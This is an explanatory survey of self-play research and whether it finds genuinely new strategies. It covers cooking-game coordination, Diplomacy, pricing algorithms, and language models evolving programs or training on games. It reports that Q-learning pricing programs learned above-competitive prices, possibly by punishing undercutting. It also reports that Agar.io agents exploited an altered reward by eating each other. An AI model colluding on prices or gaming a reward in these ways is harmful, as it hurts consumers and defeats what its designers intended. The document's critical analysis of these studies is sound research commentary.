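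In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked used for research, two cooks put ingredients in pots, then plate and serve the soup for a shared reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) reports that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but far worse when paired with a program imitating a person.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, treated this problem as a shortage of varied partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves each one at the start, halfway through and at the end. It then trains a new agent to work with all 96 saved versions. These no longer learn, so the new agent must adapt to them.

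In a study with 114 people, fictitious co-play scored higher than self-play, population training and an agent trained with an imitation of human players. People also preferred it as a partner. Including partly trained partners in its training pool mattered most. When paired with an imitation of a human player, the agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for a version trained only with fully trained partners. When paired with a partner that acted at random, the agent delivered 8.6 soups and the other version delivered 1.0.

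People and the fictitious co-play agent used both cooking pots about equally. The other agents strongly preferred one pot, a habit that works when an agent plays with copies of itself but gets in the way of a person who uses both.

The pool of training partners still contains only habits that earn the reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice. All the self-play partners make onion soup, so the agent trained with them spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes.

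Researchers can also search for different conventions directly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which rewards each new partner agent for working well with itself and badly with the existing ones. The search rediscovered several conventions that people use, which helped the resulting agent work with unfamiliar partners. People scored higher with it than with an expert human partner.

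Teiletche and colleagues found a form of mode collapse in their twenty self-play runs of Overcooked. Collecting onions and putting them in pots made up about 80% of the agents' recorded actions. No pair served a measurable share of soup, though the agents earned rewards for the earlier steps. This looks more like unfinished training than a settled convention. It still harms the next agent trained with these partners, because they fetch the onions and it never practices doing so itself.

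PopGen replaces these partners with ones that a language model designs. The model describes different ways of playing, such as specializing in carrying onions, and then writes a program for each. In Overcooked, an agent trained with such partners averaged 121 points with unfamiliar scripted partners, compared with 63 for one trained with self-play partners and 86 for CoMeDi. The results varied widely between runs, and the team did not test the agents with people. Because the language model had learned from human text, the result is evidence that known roles make useful training partners, but it doesn't show that self-play can invent those roles.

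### Safe habits and risky cooperation

Self-play can also miss a better way of cooperating because the first steps towards it are risky. Game theorists call this problem a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing.

In a small computer game called Monster-Hunt, two agents earn 5 points each if they catch a monster together, an agent that meets it alone loses 2, and an apple is worth 2. Simplify this to a single choice, and let p be the chance that the partner goes for the monster. Going for the monster then earns

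5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2

on average, which beats the apple only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. An untrained partner that chooses at random has p = 50%, so the monster earns 1.5 and the apple 2. Training pushes both agents towards apples, which makes the monster even less attractive.

Reward randomization changes the payoffs during training and then returns to the real game. If meeting the monster alone carries no penalty, hunting it earns an average of 5p points, where p is the chance that the partner also hunts. That beats the apple's 2 points once p is above 40%, so agents that start at 50% now learn to hunt together. When the penalty comes back, hunting together is still better, because it earns each agent 5 points instead of 2.

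The method was also tested in a version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents could surround prey together, but the larger one might eat its partner. They made about 0.5 joint catches on average under the normal reward and 2.2 when they shared their rewards. In a version with no penalty for losing mass, changing the reward in one way led the agents to split into smaller cells, eat pieces of each other, grow back and repeat. This earned more than the other joint strategies in that version.

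The agents' habit of feeding on each other is a better candidate for a new strategy than hunting together, which is an old idea. However, the habit exploits a reward that the designers had altered. In both cases, ordinary learning had stopped at an equilibrium that gave the agents no incentive to try other strategies.

### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy without talking, the seven players can communicate only through their moves, and an attack often needs an ally to order support for that exact move. Sometimes either ally could attack with the other's support, but the attack fails if both choose the same role.

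Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play without human games. In a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

The team tested the seven-player version with other programs, not people. If all the players are equally good, each should score about 14.3%.

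| One player | Six copies of | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among players with human habits, while SearchBot did very badly among DORAs. Even two DORAs from different runs could not work together. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that the game has several incompatible equilibria, and that self-play can converge on one far from human play. DORA's way of playing may therefore be new to people, but the scores don't show what it does differently, and nobody has described its plans as Zijlstra did for Diplodocus.

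Diplodocus, the successor, had a reason to stay near human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained it to maximize

reward − λ × (distance from human play),

where a larger λ keeps it closer to what people do. In 200 games with 62 people, two versions had the highest average scores of everyone who played more than two games. Staying near human play still left room for unusual plans, such as its naval Germany.

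### Pricing algorithms that punish

Rival sellers share an interest in high prices, and economists have long known how sellers can keep prices high without talking. Each seller charges a high price while the other does, and cuts its own price for a while if the other undercuts it. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at the high price. A seller that undercuts earns 15 for one week and 4 the next, while its rival punishes it, before prices recover. It gains 5 and then loses 6, so undercutting pays only if the seller values next week's money more than a sixth less than this week's.

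Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and usually chooses the price with the highest estimate. Each program could respond to its rival's previous price. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut for a single period, its rival also cut its price, and both prices later recovered.

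If the programs were punishing each other, this is a clear example of a strategy that the designers did not specify but that was not new. They gave no reward for punishment, but game theorists had described it in repeated games decades earlier. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an algorithm that learned a one-period punishment, a rule a firm could have programmed by hand.

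Economists disagree about whether the programs really learned to punish. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments hold prices up, and "spurious" if the programs merely fail to discover that undercutting would pay. Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the high prices to poor exploration. Their explanation is supported by a proof that collusion disappears when the programs update their estimates for all prices at once. Programs that learn only from the prices they charge can keep an outdated, low estimate of what undercutting would earn.

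The undercutting test is inconclusive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites work showing that the same fall and recovery in prices can come from strategies that don't punish and aren't equilibria. A full test would have to check every way a seller could deviate. With two prices and a memory of one round, a seller has 16 strategies, because it chooses one of two prices for each of four situations. With 15 prices it has 15²²⁵, too many to list.

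Q-learning also learns too slowly for a real market. There is evidence of collusion among German petrol stations after pricing algorithms became widely available in 2017, but high prices alone are not enough to tell whether an algorithm learned to punish undercutting or was programmed to.

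## Language models in self-play

A pricing program that learns by trial and error starts with no information about markets, so if it learns to punish a rival for undercutting, it found that strategy through its own trials. A language model, a program trained to predict text, has probably been trained on many descriptions of price wars, along with chess openings, poker tactics and most other published strategy. When it produces a strong strategy, it may be repeating something from its training data or combining two familiar ideas, and this is harder to rule out than for a program that started from random play.

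A language model can take part in self-play in two ways. In the first, it writes strategies as computer programs that compete against each other, then uses the results to write new ones. The model stays the same while the collection of programs improves. In the second, the model plays the game by writing its moves as text, and training makes the winner's choices more likely.

### A game of tag between programs

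Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) took the first approach in *Foundation Model Self-Play*. Their foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their main test was Car Tag, a chase on an open plane that the mathematician Rufus Isaacs described in 1951. The pursuer is faster than the evader but cannot turn sharply, while the evader can change direction at will.

The pursuer has 1,000 time steps to catch the evader. If it succeeds at step n, the evader earns n/1000 and the pursuer earns 1 − n/1000. Each pairing played 100 games from random starting positions.

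The model wrote each strategy as a short program that takes in the positions and returns a direction. This lets it switch to a very different strategy in one edit, such as from circling to zigzagging, while a neural network changes a little at a time.

The team compared four versions of the method. All began with the same two programs, a pursuer that heads for the evader's current position and an evader that changes direction at random every 20 steps. Each version then wrote 250 programs per side.

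| Version | What the language model receives | Which programs the method keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | The current pursuer and evader and their score | One per side |
| Novelty search | Programs from both sides, a score and a request for something different | Every program the model judges to be new |
| Quality-diversity | The same as novelty search | Every new program, plus any other program that beats its closest relative's score |
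| Open-loop | An earlier program, without any score | One per side |

A second model turned the text of each program into 64 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and these were used to find the programs closest to a new one. The language model then compared the new program with them and decided whether it was really different. The comparison covered only programs that the method had already collected, so a standard textbook technique counted as new the first time it appeared.

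### How much variety, and how good?

To compare the four versions, Dharna and colleagues reduced the 64 numbers for each program to two and divided the resulting map into 625 cells. Coverage is the number of cells that a version filled. The quality-diversity score is the best win rate in each cell, averaged over all 625 cells, with empty cells counted as zero. For example, a version that fills 100 cells with an average best win rate of 50% scores 0.08, while one that fills 50 cells with an average of 80% scores 0.064.

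The novelty-search and quality-diversity versions covered significantly more of the map than the other two. The quality-diversity version also had the highest average score, though with only three runs per version, its lead was statistically significant for evaders but not for pursuers.

The map sorts programs by their text, but programs with different text can move in nearly the same way. One of the published pursuers uses a genetic algorithm that evolves 30 candidate turns over 50 generations to find the one that brings the pursuer closest to the evader's current position after one step. The simple starting program already steers towards that position, so the two should move almost identically.

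Another program, an evader, avoids an imaginary obstacle. The code always places the obstacle at 45 degrees to the direct line of escape, and the evader runs at about 67 degrees to that line, so the strategy amounts to a fixed sidestep. Plots of the chases show a range of paths, however, so some of the variety in the programs carried over to the movements.

Anne and colleagues point out that two-sided games cause further problems for scores like these. A pursuer can have a high win rate because it met weak evaders, and all the variety in a set of chases may come from one side. Dharna and colleagues addressed the first problem by testing every program against a shared pool, which included human-designed strategies and strong and randomly chosen programs from each version.

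In a final tournament, the best pursuers from all four versions matched or beat the human-designed ones. The vanilla and quality-diversity versions also produced evaders about as good as the best human-designed evader, which the other two versions struggled to do. According to the paper's abstract, the two more successful versions surpass strong human designs, but the differences in the tournament were not statistically significant. The tournament also included only a few human designs. Mathematicians have worked out the best play for the classic version of this chase, which would be a harder standard.

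The paper claims novelty mainly for its method. It presents the method as the first in which foundation models improve both sides of a competition, and as the first quality-diversity search that does not need a person to choose the kinds of variety in advance. It describes the strategies as diverse and effective, and as a step towards open-ended discovery, but does not show that any of them was new to people.

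Engineers would recognize most of the methods. The programs predicted the opponent's position with Kalman filters, a standard technique for tracking moving objects, or chose a direction with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the model already knew strategies for such problems from textbooks and public code. That would explain why the open-loop version, which never saw a score, still produced a strong pursuer. In a second, text-based game about guarding a secret, the versions with feedback did much better than the open-loop one, so the search contributed more there.

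### Fighting for memory in Core War

Core War is a less familiar subject for a language model. Players write programs, called warriors, in a small language called Redcode, and the warriors fight in a circular memory of 8,000 cells. A warrior can split into many processes, and a process dies if it runs an instruction called DAT. A bomber scatters DATs through memory, a replicator copies itself faster than others can destroy it, and a scanner looks for an enemy before attacking. Human players developed these strategies decades ago.

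Kumar and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini a short Redcode manual and example programs, and asked it to write and modify warriors. Each step of a battle has the same total reward, which the surviving warriors split equally. In a battle between two warriors, the rewards add up to 2 points, so a warrior that eliminates its rival halfway through earns 1.5 points (0.5 from the first half and 1 from the second), and the rival earns 0.5.

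Within each round, the method sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one of each type. A weak but unusual warrior can therefore survive long enough to lead to a better one. When the team removed this sorting, results got worse, especially in later rounds.

The first experiment evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 warriors that people had written.

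| Warriors | Share of human warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| A single attempt by the language model, on average | 1.7% |
| A set chosen by taking the best of eight attempts | 22.1% |
| All the evolved specialists together | 89.1% |

The last two figures count a human warrior as beaten if any member of the set beat it. The model could not write a strong warrior from memory, because its first attempts would then have done better. But each specialist came from 1,000 rounds of changes, while the comparison set came from only eight attempts at a time, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from feedback and how much from extra attempts.

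The second experiment started from 96 different human-written warriors and trained each new warrior against all the past champions of its run. The paper measures a champion's generality as the share of 317 human warriors that it beat or tied. One of the best warriors beat about 80% of them. Training against a longer history also produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than training only against the latest champion, as game theory predicts.

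Warriors from separate runs became more alike in behavior, but their code did not converge. Kumar and colleagues represented behavior as a warrior's list of scores against the human opponents. The researchers compare this result to evolution, in which mammals and insects developed eyes independently and in different ways.

The convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. The warriors' results converged, but their strategies may not have. Two warriors that beat almost every opponent will have similar lists of scores even if one wins by bombing and the other by replicating.

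One warrior the team singled out combines bombing with replication. Players already knew both techniques, so this is at most a new combination. The paper reports no check of whether a human player had combined them before. The warrior's explanatory comments are not good evidence either, because the language model wrote them and they may be wrong.

### Training on games played in words

In the second approach, the language model improves through training. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three simple games: noughts and crosses, a tiny form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation over resources. The same model plays both sides. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then its move, and at the end the winner's reward is +1 and the loser's is −1.

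Some seats have an advantage, so the method subtracts each seat's average result in that game from the player's result. If the first player usually averages +0.4, a win for that player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing during training, and its results on other tasks got worse.

The training was meant to improve general reasoning. It raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%, even though the games contained none of the test questions. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%, so learning from wins and losses helped more than learning from good examples.

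Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, a version of Google's Gemini. The learner's win rate against Gemini rose from 0 to 62.5%, but its gains on the reasoning tests leveled off. In self-play, the learner won about 51% to 52% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training, which they interpret as a sign that the challenge kept pace with the learner. A learner that had stopped improving would also win about half its games, so the reasoning tests are better evidence of improvement.

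The researchers then used another language model to look for recurring habits of reasoning. The trained model more often worked through cases, calculated expected values and looked for patterns. It calculated expected values in 78% of its late games but only 28% of its mathematics solutions, so some habits carried over better than others. All three are ordinary methods that mathematics students learn. The games also left little room for new strategies, because people had completely solved both noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker long before.

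*Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding only wins and losses teaches game-specific habits. Its method gives extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks useful elsewhere, and the paper reports gains in mathematics and programming.

The best-documented gains from 2026 come from *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which expanded the supply of games. One language model writes the rules of a new game and another turns them into code. A model from a different family then codes the same rules independently, and the method discards the game if the two versions ever produce different results. This produced 26 new games. Adding the three SPIRAL games and making many changes to rules, board size and notation brought the total to 336 variants.

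A model meets each variant only a few times, so the average result for a seat is unreliable. GameSmith combines the average from other recent plays of the same game, y, with a prediction from the game's features, m:

b = (K · y + κ · m) / (K + κ).

K is the number of other plays and κ sets the weight of the prediction. If the other four plays averaged 0.5, the prediction is 0.1 and κ is 4, then the expected result is (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1)/(4 + 4) = 0.3. A win therefore counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3, before a further adjustment for how good each position was.

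The table shows the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 reasoning tests, in percent.

| Stage of training | Three SPIRAL games | GameSmith's games |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| After imitating a larger model's self-play | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| After its own self-play, with SPIRAL's adjustment | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| After its own self-play, with GameSmith's adjustment | Not tested | 64.9 |

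Imitating the larger model accounted for 17 of the 19.4 points gained, and the model's own self-play added the other 2.4. Across the four models the team trained, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Training on reasoning examples unrelated to games raised the same small model to 60.8, close to its score after imitating game play. For one of the other models, such examples led to a score 5.8 points higher than the games did. The invented games seem to be useful practice, but these scores measure reasoning and cannot show whether the model found a new way to win.

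### Telling recall from discovery

One way to test for recall is to change the game. A model may have read how to play noughts and crosses but not how to play when nobody may take the center on the first move. GameSmith's variants suit this test because they separate two kinds of change. Some change only the marks or the coordinates, which leaves the game the same, so a model that does worse on them was probably relying on familiar text. Others change a rule, which can make a familiar strategy fail. Li and colleagues replayed games with the same random events under each rule change and found that the changes altered from 2% to 100% of the results.

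They used the variants mainly for training, but others could use them to test recall. Newly invented games are a stronger test, though they need careful filtering. Li and colleagues cite GG-Bench, in which only 126 of 1,000 two-player games written by a language model passed checks such as whether a trained player could win them. Even an invented game may be close to an old one. GameSmith builds its games from three templates for placing pieces, betting and bargaining, so advice about bluffing in poker may still apply to many of them. Success in an invented game would show that a model can work out a strategy it has not read, but the general idea behind it could still be old.

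Checking whether a strategy is already known tests novelty more directly. Dharna and colleagues compared new programs only with their own archive. Kumar and colleagues had 317 human-written warriors but used them to measure strength. They also had a numerical description of every warrior's code, so they could have looked for the human warrior closest to each evolved one. Comparing code might still miss a human warrior that carries out the same plan with different instructions, so someone would also need to watch how the programs fight.

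Another approach is to remove the model's prior knowledge. Dharna and colleagues did this for Car Tag by replacing the language model with random edits to the starting programs. With unrestricted edits, none of the resulting programs ran. When the team allowed only hand-chosen changes, such as replacing one number with another, about half of them ran. But these programs filled one of the map's 625 cells after 250 rounds, and only four for pursuers and two for evaders after 100,000.

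The language model's knowledge was essential to the variety in Car Tag, which fits the suspicion that it was recalling known methods. The open-loop version is evidence against recall, because it shows what the model can do from memory without learning from results. The model's poor first attempts in Core War are the same kind of evidence. In early tests, Kumar and colleagues also found that larger language models did not do significantly better, although they would presumably remember more about the game. Kumar and colleagues say evolution without a language model is possible but would be far slower, and they report no such run.

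Removing all of the model's knowledge also removes its ability to write working code. A fairer test would use a model that can still do this but was trained on text that leaves out the game and its strategies.

Researchers can test whether a language model chooses well among known tricks by comparing its programs with random recombinations of those tricks. Suppose a researcher lists 20 known tricks for a game and writes a working program for each of the 190 possible pairs. If the best of these programs do as well as the model's, trial and selection are enough to explain the results. If the model reaches the same quality after far fewer attempts, it is good at picking combinations. If the model's programs beat every pair, they may contain a trick missing from the list or combine three tricks instead of two.

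The random edits in Car Tag changed fragments of code instead of combining complete strategies, so they are not a test of this kind. The best-of-eight comparison in Core War is closer, because it picks the most successful of several independent attempts. But the language model wrote all of those attempts, so its own tendencies determined which combinations it tried.

Experts have also seen some novelty in AI-generated mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes a 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős as an apparently new use of known tools. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computing theory. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked on the conjecture, at first found much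 of the proof unclear. None of this shows that self-play was the cause. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, but this describes only how the company used the model, and not its training.
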